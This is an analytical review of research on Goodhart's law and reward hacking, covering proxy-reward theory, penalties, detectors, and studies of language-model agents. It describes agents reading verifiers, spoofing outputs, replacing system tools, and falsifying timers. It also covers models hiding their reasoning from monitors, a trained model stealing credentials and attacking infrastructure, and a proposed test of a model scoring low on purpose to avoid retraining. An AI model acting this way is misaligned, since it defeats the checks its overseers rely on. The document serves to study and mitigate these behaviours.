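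Applying the causal category would have added a warning about the first remedy. Manheim had argued in 2018 that a system with a faulty model of its actions' effects will also misjudge its own impact. Such a system can't reliably hold the omitted attributes fixed, even if it tries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say this remedy is hard to implement, but the reason they give is that the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

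### Sudden failures in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies for four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari flying game. They sorted the proxies by the type of design mistake. A misweighted proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures too small an area, such as only the roads near a junction.

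They then made the agents more capable, mostly by enlarging their neural networks, and checked whether V fell. Counting their results by kind gives:

| Kind of error | Proxies | V fell | V fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine proxies are too few to show that ontological errors are the most dangerous, but they would be a reasonable place to look first.

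One of the sudden failures happened where cars join a highway. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed (U) went up, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average commuting time got much worse, because the stopped car never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behavior a phase transition. Phase transitions make it hard to predict failures by extrapolating from weaker agents, because the weaker agents behave well.

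A poor correlation between U and V doesn't explain these failures. In most cases the two were strongly correlated early in training and still fairly strongly at the end. Only the average-speed proxy at the junction had a negative correlation.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect problematic agents by comparing their choices with those of a trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector did badly on at least one task. One scored 88.1% on the epidemic task but 57.1% on the traffic task whose proxy had the wrong scope. Another scored 45.2% and 74.6% on the same two tasks.

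They don't cite the 2018 paper, and their three kinds don't correspond one-to-one with its categories. The kinds describe how the proxy was written, so a designer can identify them before training, whereas Garrabrant's categories describe what happens under optimization, which is harder to know in advance.

Still, the existing work on the categories could have helped in two places. Some agents in the flying game exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. None of the three kinds covers this, because the fault was in the simulator, but Krakovna and Kumar's chain places such faults between the design and the implementation. Pan and colleagues could also have used their experiment to test Demski and Garrabrant's suggestion that the four mechanisms appear in a fixed order, but they did not examine when each one appeared.

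### Proxies that nobody can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalized the question of whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimize without limit. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. Two reward functions, U and V, are hackable if one policy scores higher on U while another scores higher on V. Otherwise they are unhackable. Whether an imperfect proxy can be unhackable depends on which policies one considers.

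One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If U rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because U gives a higher score to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning the other two rooms. If U rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the pair is unhackable, because ignoring the kitchen can create ties but never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

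This works only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, gives both U and V an expected value of 0.5. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time gives an expected U of 0.4 and an expected V of 1.4. The first policy has the higher U but the lower V, so the pair is now hackable.

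Their first theorem generalizes this. A reward function is trivial if it rates all the policies in a set equally, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies identically. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, the set also contains every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then two reward functions that are non-trivial and unhackable on the whole set must be equivalent.

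This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often an agent takes each action in each state. Unless U and V increase in the same direction, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The same is true among policies that already score well on U, because that set also contains an open set, and among nearly deterministic policies.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues claim in their second theorem that for any V there is a non-trivial, unhackable U that is not equivalent to V, provided at least two of the policies behave differently. This is slightly wrong, because if there are exactly two policies and V prefers one, U must agree with V (and be equivalent), disagree (and be hackable) or rate the policies equally (and be trivial). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the policies'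 visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts tiny disagreements between U and V, as well as policies with a low U and a high V, which an agent is unlikely to find while maximizing U. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. A proxy that is hackable under this definition may therefore cause no trouble, though an unhackable one is safe.

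They cite the 2018 paper twice, once for its list of four mechanisms and once for Goodhart's law in general. The theorem doesn't need the categories, because it concerns how U and V rank policies, not how an agent gets from one policy to another. This makes it general but not very informative, since almost every real proxy is hackable and a designer still has to find out which failures are likely and how bad they would be.

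Skalse and colleagues also consider the line that Krakovna and Kumar draw between tampering with the reward (causal) and games like the boat race (extremal) imprecise. They treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and point out that a reward function can penalize it like any other behaviour if the environment's states record its effects.

### The geometry of a falling reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of why V so often rises first and falls later. The existence of a policy with a higher U and a lower V doesn't explain that pattern. The paper, which Skalse co-authored, starts from the same linearity.

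They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and its corners are deterministic policies. With two states and two actions, each point has four coordinates, but the polytope is two-dimensional because the numbers constrain each other.

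A reward function is then a direction, and improving a policy means moving in that direction. Karwowski and colleagues discard the part of each reward that no change of policy can affect, then measure the angle between U and V. If the angle is zero, U and V rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the direction of U also raises V until the policy reaches a side of the polytope. Raising U further then requires moving along that side, which may lower V.

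Suppose U increases straight up, and V increases in a direction 60 degrees to the right of that. If both start at 0, moving up two units raises U to 2 and V to 1. The policy then hits a wall that slopes up and to the left at 45 degrees. Following the wall up one more unit also moves the policy one unit to the left, so U rises to 3 but V falls to about 0.63. If V had been only 30 degrees from U, V would have risen from about 1.73 to 2.10 in that last step.

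Later walls are riskier, because each new stretch of the path gains less U per unit of distance and so points further away from the direction of U. Karwowski and colleagues use this in a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit θ on the angle between U and V. Training stops when the gain in U per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the direction of U. In the example, sliding along the wall gives 0.71 times that gain, so training should stop at the wall if θ is 60° (sin θ = 0.87) but can continue if θ is 30° (sin θ = 0.5).

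For any V within θ of U, the rule guarantees that V never falls along the way. Someone who underestimates θ loses the guarantee.

To find out how common the fall is, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones. In each they drew V at random, drew an unrelated reward Z from the same distribution, and mixed the two to make the proxy:

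U = (1 − t)V + tZ

The experiments used ten values of t between 0 and 1, so the proxies ranged from excellent to useless. In 19.3% of the experiments, V rose and then fell. That figure depends on the choice of environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. In a follow-up that varied one factor at a time, larger angles were weakly correlated with larger falls (0.29). The number of states made no detectable difference.

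The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of V, depending on the environment. In the random environments, the mean loss was about 10% and the median only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs lost a great deal.

Karwowski and colleagues cite the 2018 paper once, as an elaboration of Goodhart's law. Their picture closely resembles Garrabrant's circle example of extremal Goodhart, in which the boundary also causes the problem. They could have gotten the picture from the extremal category, but not the angle or the stopping rule.

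The regressional category would have added something that Karwowski and colleagues mostly missed. Dividing U by 1 − t changes no rankings and leaves V plus an independent error, which is the regressional case. If all the rewards came from the same normal distribution, the average V over all the true rewards that could have produced a given proxy would keep rising with U. V would fall only in particular runs, where the noise happened to favor lower V. This holds only approximately for their experiments, which used uniform distributions that differed between kinds of state.

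The way the proxies were built probably explains why stopping early lost so much reward. The stopping rule protects against the worst true reward V within the angle θ of the proxy, but continuing was better on average. The paper notes that most of the possible true rewards would still increase after the stopping point, but doesn't connect this to how the proxies were built. The same experiment therefore looks like extremal Goodhart in a single run and regressional Goodhart in the average over many runs.

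### Correlated proxies

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, nearly every proxy is hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that covers only reasonable proxies and real failures. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before training on human feedback. U counts as a proxy for V if the two have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing U produces a policy with a lower V than the base policy.

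The definition allows U and V to differ by any amount in places the base policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent which stays close enough to the base policy is nonetheless safe. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy visits each state and action by how often the base policy does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1.

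Garrabrant's toy proxy, in which V equals U up to 999 but is 0 at 1,000, illustrates the bound. Under a base policy that picks numbers at random, r is 0.994. A policy that always picks 1,000 has a χ² of 1,000. The bound allows V to fall by about 501, and V falls by 499. A policy that picks at random from the top half has a χ² of about 1. The bound guarantees that V rises by at least 220, and V rises by 249. This second policy is a quantilizer, so the bound supports Garrabrant's preferred remedy for extremal Goodhart, though Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at it differently.

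Chi-squared divergence also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in KL penalties. In the earlier example, where one answer in 10,000 earns an extremely high score, the KL divergence is tiny but the chi-squared divergence is about ten billion. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is still about 100,000 and far outweighs the gain of about 100 in average reward.

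The second change they propose is to penalize a policy for differing from the base policy in the states it visits, as well as in the actions it chooses. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual at every step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range.

They compared the penalties in five environments. The table shows the median V over five runs, where higher is better:

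| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. The new penalty did best in each row, but its advantage over the usual KL penalty was small for the chatbot, where the two changes reduce to one. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, which a developer could find only by measuring V.

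The glucose simulator also shows that what counts as a failure depends on what researchers choose as V. Pan and colleagues took V to be the patient's expected costs and U to be health risk. Their larger agents counted as failures because they gave more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as V and a proxy that prioritizes saving money.

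Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2018 paper only in a group of references on Goodhart's law, but their definition is close to extremal Goodhart, since the correlation holds in familiar states and breaks down in unfamiliar ones. The definition excludes most regressional failures, because independent error can't push average V below its starting value. It doesn't distinguish extremal from causal failures, and blocking the ramp could be either. This hardly matters for their purposes, because the same penalty discourages both.

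Two later papers build on the concept. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) improved the bound by working out the worst V consistent with a given r. If r is 0.8, χ² is 1 and U rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the original bound guarantees a rise in V of about 0.38, and theirs guarantees 0.46. Agents trained against this worst case had better worst-case results than agents trained with the original penalty. Liu and colleagues also stress that both bounds are limited because V could be arbitrarily bad in states the base policy never visits.

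### Tracking the correlation during training

The correlation between U and V can also serve as a warning sign. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) introduced the Goodhart Divergence Metric, which measures this correlation over a moving window of recent training answers. Sahoo and Shenk expect it to be near 1 while the reward works well and to drift towards zero or below as the proxy fails.

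Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. Among those responses, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the figure after training is based on only about 35 answers. They trained the model only once.

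The metric ended at −0.020, and Sahoo and Shenk conclude that U had become decoupled from V. But the metric stayed near zero throughout training, and the model had started at chance, so there was little correlation between U and V to begin with. The result shows that U was a bad proxy, but it doesn't show that optimization made U a worse one.

Research on regressional Goodhart suggests a deeper problem with the metric, which is that the correlation can fall under harmless selection as well as real damage. In the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, the correlation among high-scoring answers falls to zero while expected V keeps rising, so a developer would also have to track the average of V. Sahoo and Shenk did track it, and it stayed near zero while U climbed, which is better evidence of failure than the correlation. They cite Goodhart and Gao et al. but not the 2018 paper.

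A second diagnostic failed in a way that fits the causal category. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score for how lawyerly an answer looks, and it rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, for nearly all answers. They had not trained the model on this score, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so training raised both through this shared cause. They conclude that a diagnostic should not share features with the proxy it monitors.

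The categories are less useful for the main open question about the experiment, which is whether the model learned to avoid giving a verdict or ran out of tokens before reaching one. The instructions asked for the verdict at the end, and the model's answers grew until they filled the 256-token limit. Both explanations involve the same proxy and the same neglect of V, so the four categories don't separate them. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which one is correct.

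## Reward hacking observed in language model agents

A language model agent that writes code or administers a computer usually gets its score from a verifier, a program that tests the finished work. The goal V is for the agent to do the task as the task's designer intended, and the proxy U is whether the tests pass. The agent can often read or change files that the verifier relies on, so it has more ways to raise U than a model that only writes answers.

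In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of these exploits. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to look for ways past the verifier. After more than 40,000 trials, and a more intensive round on 395 of the tasks, they confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 tasks. Their dataset has 3,632 trajectories (records of an agent's reasoning, commands and results) in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 got past the verifier by cheating. They gave each trajectory one or more of 11 labels for what the agent did, for a total of 6,447 labels, or about 1.8 per trajectory.

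### Sorting the exploits

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) states that these 11 types map onto the four Goodhart categories, but assigns only four of the types. The last column below gives the closest match under the 2018 definitions.

| Exploit type | Trajectories | Belenky and colleagues | Closest 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation (passes the tests with no real logic) | 2,243 | Extremal | Causal or extremal |
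| Output spoofing (fabricates the expected output) | 1,071 | Extremal | Causal, by an intermediary |
| Constraint loophole (keeps to the letter of the task but not its intent) | 849 | Causal | Extremal, by model insufficiency |
| Structural extraction (reads the verifier or the answer key) | 529 | Adversarial | None on its own |
| Binary hijacking (replaces system tools or libraries) | 428 | Not assigned | Causal, by metric manipulation |
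| Input tampering (changes shared files or settings) | 322 | Not assigned | Causal, by metric manipulation |
| Metric spoofing (falsifies timers, counters or scores) | 236 | Not assigned | Causal, by metric manipulation |

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the verifier tests the program on a single list. An agent opens the verifier, finds the sorted version of that list, and writes a program that prints it whatever the input. This hack combines structural extraction, output spoofing and a hollow implementation, so under the mapping, it is both adversarial and extremal. Real agents behaved similarly in the trajectories that Belenky and colleagues examined, typically inspecting the verifier early on and exploiting it afterwards.

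The causal category fits this example better. A program that really sorts (V) produces the right output, which makes the test pass (U). The agent supplies the output directly, so the test passes without V. Garrabrant's criterion in *Goodhart Taxonomy* also supports the causal category, because the problem disappears if we only select among existing programs. If people wrote those programs in earnest, without seeing the verifier, nearly all that passed would sort correctly.

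The hollow program is more like Krakovna and Kumar's robot, which got the top score whether or not it broke the vase, than like an extremal case. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a change of regime, the relation between U and V changes once U passes some value. Here U is only pass or fail, and the hollow program scores no higher than an honest one. There is still a case for calling it extremal, since whoever wrote the verifier had honest programs in mind and a hollow one is very different from them.

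Belenky and colleagues' examples of extremal and causal Goodhart are so similar that an agent that writes empty tests could fit either category. Their extremal example is an agent that is asked to maximize test coverage and writes tests that run every line but check nothing. Their causal example is a model that writes passing tests without the careful work that normally makes tests a sign of good code.

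Constraint loopholes are the reverse case. Suppose a task forbids an agent from importing a certain library, and the agent pastes the library's code into its own file. The agent hasn't tampered with anything, and the rule didn't cover copying. Krakovna and Kumar would classify this as extremal, as they did the boat race, because the agent did what the stated objective rewarded. Belenky and colleagues classify it as causal.

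Reading the verifier does not raise U until the agent uses what it learned. Whether the reading is adversarial depends on why the agent did it, and in this dataset the researchers had told the agent to look for exploits.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Belenky and colleagues define extremal Goodhart as the range where more optimization makes V worse, but several mechanisms can produce that outcome. They define regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under pressure, which is closer to the original extremal category. Their adversarial category covers any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between U and V, even if it has no goal of its own, so every hack in the dataset counts as adversarial.

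The clearest causal cases are among the types they left unassigned. Replacing a system tool or falsifying a timer is plainly metric manipulation, and Krakovna and Kumar had already classified reward tampering as causal in 2019.

### A detector trained on three flags

Belenky and colleagues built their detector without using the categories. Each trajectory in the dataset has three yes-or-no flags, which record whether the agent earned the reward, whether it hacked, and whether it was prompted to hack. They trained a small neural network to turn trajectories into points, so that the distance between two points reflected how many flags differed. A hollow implementation and a stolen answer key have identical flags, so training pulled their points together, even though the first is extremal and the second is adversarial under the mapping.

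A simple classifier then used the points to pick out hacks. On 442 trajectories, it caught about 91% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs. GPT-5.4, judging the same trajectories, caught 71% of the hacks. By the paper's rough estimate, the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much to run as GPT-5.4.

The researchers first tried to derive a taxonomy from the data. They grouped similar trajectories, asked a language model to name each group, added the names to the flags and trained again. Three rounds produced four names, such as "fabricate-verifier-outputs". But the groups were almost unrelated to whether an agent had hacked, and the names mostly reflected the wording of the naming prompt, so the researchers abandoned the approach.

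Belenky and colleagues leave two tasks to future work: labelling each trajectory with a Goodhart category and recording the verifier defect that made the hack possible. They write that each category implies a different mitigation, but they don't say what those mitigations are. Recording the defect would probably be more useful, because it usually shows what to repair. If an agent replaced a system tool, the verifier needs its own copy of the tool, and if an agent printed a stored answer, the verifier needs inputs that the agent has not seen.

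### The vocabulary of other reports

Most of the other main reports on reward hacking cover different questions. In 2025, Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack in the environments used for production training. According to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), hacking drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

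Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, cite Anthropic's paper and another from 2025, *School of Reward Hacks*, as evidence that hacking can generalize in this way. Hacking does not always do so. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute followed up Anthropic's work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and, as their title suggests, found only some of the effect. Another experiment, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found, as its title says, reward hacking without egregious misalignment when training used only RL.

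The four categories explain why a high value of the proxy U stops indicating a high value of the goal V, but they don't explain how exploiting U changes the agent.

Meek and colleagues tried to reduce hacking in a model that had already learned it. They used coding tasks with deliberately garbled tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. They labelled passages of the model's reasoning according to whether it was hacking or declining to hack, found a direction in its internal activity that separated the two, and limited how far the activity could move in that direction. This significantly reduced hacking with few resources. The method requires labels only for the decision to hack, not for the mechanism.

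An April 2026 survey has a classification of its own. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, invoke Goodhart's law in general terms and then sort hacks into four levels by what the model exploits:

- At the feature level, it exaggerates surface traits that raters like, such as length or agreement.
- At the representation level, it skips the work behind an answer, for example by inventing the reasoning.
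- At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of the judge.
- At the environment level, it changes the tests, logs or tools.

They expect models to move up these levels as capabilities improve. The survey describes two of the Goodhart mechanisms without naming them. The traits it describes at the feature level correlate with high scores but do not cause success, which is the causal mechanism. It explains proxy failure in general by the extremal mechanism, in which optimization pushes answers into regions the evaluator's training data hardly covered.

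The levels are easier to apply to agents than the Goodhart categories are, because a trajectory shows which files an agent changed. Replacing a system tool, for example, is an environment-level hack regardless of the agent's aims. *Terminal Wrench* and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) share this advantage. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants two kinds of hack, a hidden solution and readable tests, in 89 tasks so that researchers can reliably tell when an agent uses one.

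Rogero doesn't use the four names either, although he wrote his review for MIRI, which announced the taxonomy in 2018. He organizes the evidence by how sophisticated the cheating is and where it happens. In June 2026, the company Cursor had 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark reviewed by an auditor model, which classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it. In July, OpenAI models attacked the model repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Results are mixed on whether more capable models reward hack more often.

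### Whether a model that games its grader is an adversary

The attack on Hugging Face looks like the adversarial effect that Gao and colleagues warned of in 2022. But the original definition of adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with a goal W that conflicts with V. It isn't obvious that a trained model has such a goal, or what it would be.

In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant say that their example of causal Goodhart, a teacher who changes test scores, assumes the teacher is the regulator, the person using the metric. If the teacher is an agent working under somebody else's metric, the case is different. With a language model, the developer is the regulator, so which category its reward hacking falls into depends on whether the model counts as an agent with aims or as something the developer is adjusting.

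A model may hack purely out of habit, for example if it has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped without representing the grader. The model then has no separate goal W, and the failure is causal, because skipping a test raises the proxy U without improving the true goal V.

Alternatively, the model may aim for a high score. This closely matches the 2018 account of the cobra effect, in which the regulator's incentive changes the agent's goal from W to W + U. The agent then finds and changes something that affects U and that the regulator overlooked. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as adversarial Goodhart but also describe it as a form of causal Goodhart that uses metric manipulation, so such a model belongs in both categories. The match isn't perfect, because the paper describes an agent that already has goals when the regulator offers the incentive, whereas training also helps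 to create the model's goals.

The model may also have a different goal and pursue high scores only because they help it achieve that goal, perhaps by protecting the model from retraining. This is adversarial misalignment, and Garrabrant's treacherous turn is the extreme case.

The remedy for reward hacking depends on its cause. If a model hacks out of habit, repairing the verifier should stop the habit from being rewarded. If it seeks high scores, a better grader should improve its behavior wherever it predicts that it will be graded. But a model with a separate long-term goal could satisfy even a perfect grader and still pursue that goal when it was not being graded.

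The Terminal-Wrench data can't show which kind of model is involved. The data that Belenky and colleagues used contain only four of the eight possible combinations of the three flags, and none of the four represents an agent that hacked without being told to. The models did respond differently to the instruction to hack. In the final round, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 in 9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. These legitimate solutions could reflect reluctance to cheat, or only a failure to find an exploit before finding a solution.

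Reward hacking is better evidence of a habit when the model has been told not to do it. Rogero reproduces results from 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. With the original prompt, 80% of runs involved reward hacking. The rate was still 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended. A strong habit could explain these results, but obedience alone can't.

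Models often explain their actions in their written reasoning. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older hacks, which systems usually found by accident, with those of recent models, which often reason about how they are evaluated and then cheat on purpose. But training can easily make this reasoning unreliable as evidence. Rogero notes that if developers monitor the reasoning and use the monitor's verdicts in the training signal, models can learn to obscure their reasoning while they continue to hack.

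In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a model's aims without relying on what it writes about them. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the grader gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. A model that uses comprehensions out of habit should show no gap, because the habit does not depend on beliefs about the grader.

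They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. As a check, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that some models act on what they believe the grader rewards. It rules out pure habit in those models, but it cannot distinguish the cobra effect from adversarial misalignment. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both models that value approval for itself and models that use it to protect another goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motivations close to reward-seeking are plausible and carry different risks.

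In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model, which they call Hacker-Opus, stole credentials, attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks. Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

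This pattern fits a model that optimises for a high score on the current task, so Hacker-Opus is probably an example of the cobra effect, both adversarial and causal. The absence of longer-term goals is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Qi and colleagues also found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model was misaligned at all.

A more decisive test would make a high score interfere with any longer-term goal the model has. Researchers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to convince a model that a high score on some task leads to retraining that would change its goals, and that a low score does not. A model that cares only about its current score would still try for a high one. If the model instead scored low on purpose, but not when the documents said retraining would leave its goals unchanged, that would be strong evidence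 of a separate goal W, and so of adversarial Goodhart in Garrabrant's original sense.

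## Metrics applied to people and to published models

Teachers, job applicants and AI companies clearly have goals of their own, while it is hard to establish whether a language model does. Adversarial Goodhart should therefore be easy to find wherever someone uses a metric to rank or reward these people and companies. The four categories should also be useful in such cases, because whoever chose the metric can often change it.

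### Case studies of failed metrics

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, summarize each of the four categories in a line or two before they turn to metrics that failed in practice. They don't use the category names for these cases, which they group under four principles of their own: metrics are only proxies, people game them, metrics favour the short term, and companies collect many of them in addictive environments.

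The English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or moved stretchers into hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen within that time.

The categories would have helped to distinguish cancelling operations from relabelling stretchers. Cancelling an operation shortens the emergency queue but harms patients whom the target leaves out, who are much like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Relabelling a stretcher changes only the record, which is metric manipulation. An honest audit of the records would catch the relabelling but not the cancelled operations.

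Another case doesn't fit the categories well because the proxy was poor before anyone optimized for it. Researchers found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Their data showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, not who had had one, so the model mostly picked out people who use a lot of health care.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria instead. Their advice is the same for all four categories of Goodhart's law, so they use the taxonomy only as background.

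### Manheim's remedies

Manheim helped write the taxonomy but doesn't organize his advice around it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) reduces the failures to three problems: the correlation between metric and goal collapses, the metric distorts the system, or the goal is incoherent. The published version, *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), adds unsuitable data as a fourth. It also puts the main extremal problem (extrapolating to extreme cases) and the main causal problem (rewarding something that doesn't cause the goal) under a single heading.

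The four Goodhart categories don't cover incoherent goals. Each category requires a goal V that the proxy can diverge from, but a committee whose members want different things from a school may not have one.

He does not match his remedies to the categories, but most of them have a fairly clear counterpart:

| Remedy | How it helps | Category | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversification (use several measures) | Independent errors partly cancel out | Regressional | People are less sure what to aim for |
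| Limited maximization (reward reaching a standard) | Reduces the pressure | Extremal | Nobody has a reason to exceed the standard |
| Causal forethought (work out what affects the goal) | Reveals ways to raise U without V | Causal | Takes time and expertise |
| Secrecy | People can't aim at U | Adversarial | Seems unfair, and people eventually guess the metric |
| Post hoc specification (choose the metric afterwards) | People can't aim at U | Adversarial | Delays feedback and allows favouritism |
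| Randomization (leave the weights to chance) | Gaming any one measure pays less | Adversarial | Seems unfair and weakens incentives |

Suppose a job has four parts, and the employer pays a bonus of 8 for good results on one of them. Faking those results costs an employee 3, for a profit of 5. If the employer instead picks which part to reward at random after the work is done, faking one part earns an average bonus of 2, for an average loss of 1. But honest work on a single part pays no better than faking it. Randomization therefore works best when the employee can improve all four parts together.

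Using several different metrics makes gaming harder, since they usually call for different behaviour. But Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on all the tests. Similarly, an ensemble of reward models helps only when its members don't share an error.

Half of this table addresses adversarial Goodhart. But secrecy, post hoc specification and randomization all rely on people not knowing exactly what U will be, so they share the weakness Garrabrant saw in secret metrics when the adversary is very capable.

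The taxonomy may have influenced this advice more than the text shows. In the 2018 version, Manheim thanks Demski and Garrabrant for prompting his initial interest in Goodhart's law. But he could have written nearly all of the advice without the four categories.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It scores each model using these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish the best result and keep the others private.

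Suppose that all 27 variants have a true score of 1,200, and that voting adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one variant will score 1,200 on average, but the highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,220. If the company publishes only that score, it raises U by about 20 points without raising V. If new voters judged the same variant, its score would on average return to 1,200. This is an extreme case of regressional Goodhart, because the winner's whole advantage is error.

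Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 as well, the best of 27 will score about 1,228, and half of the extra 28 points will reflect higher quality. Private testing can therefore help a company find its best model while exaggerating how good that model is.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, tested this by entering two identical copies of a model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can use that noise to inflate its score by picking the higher result.

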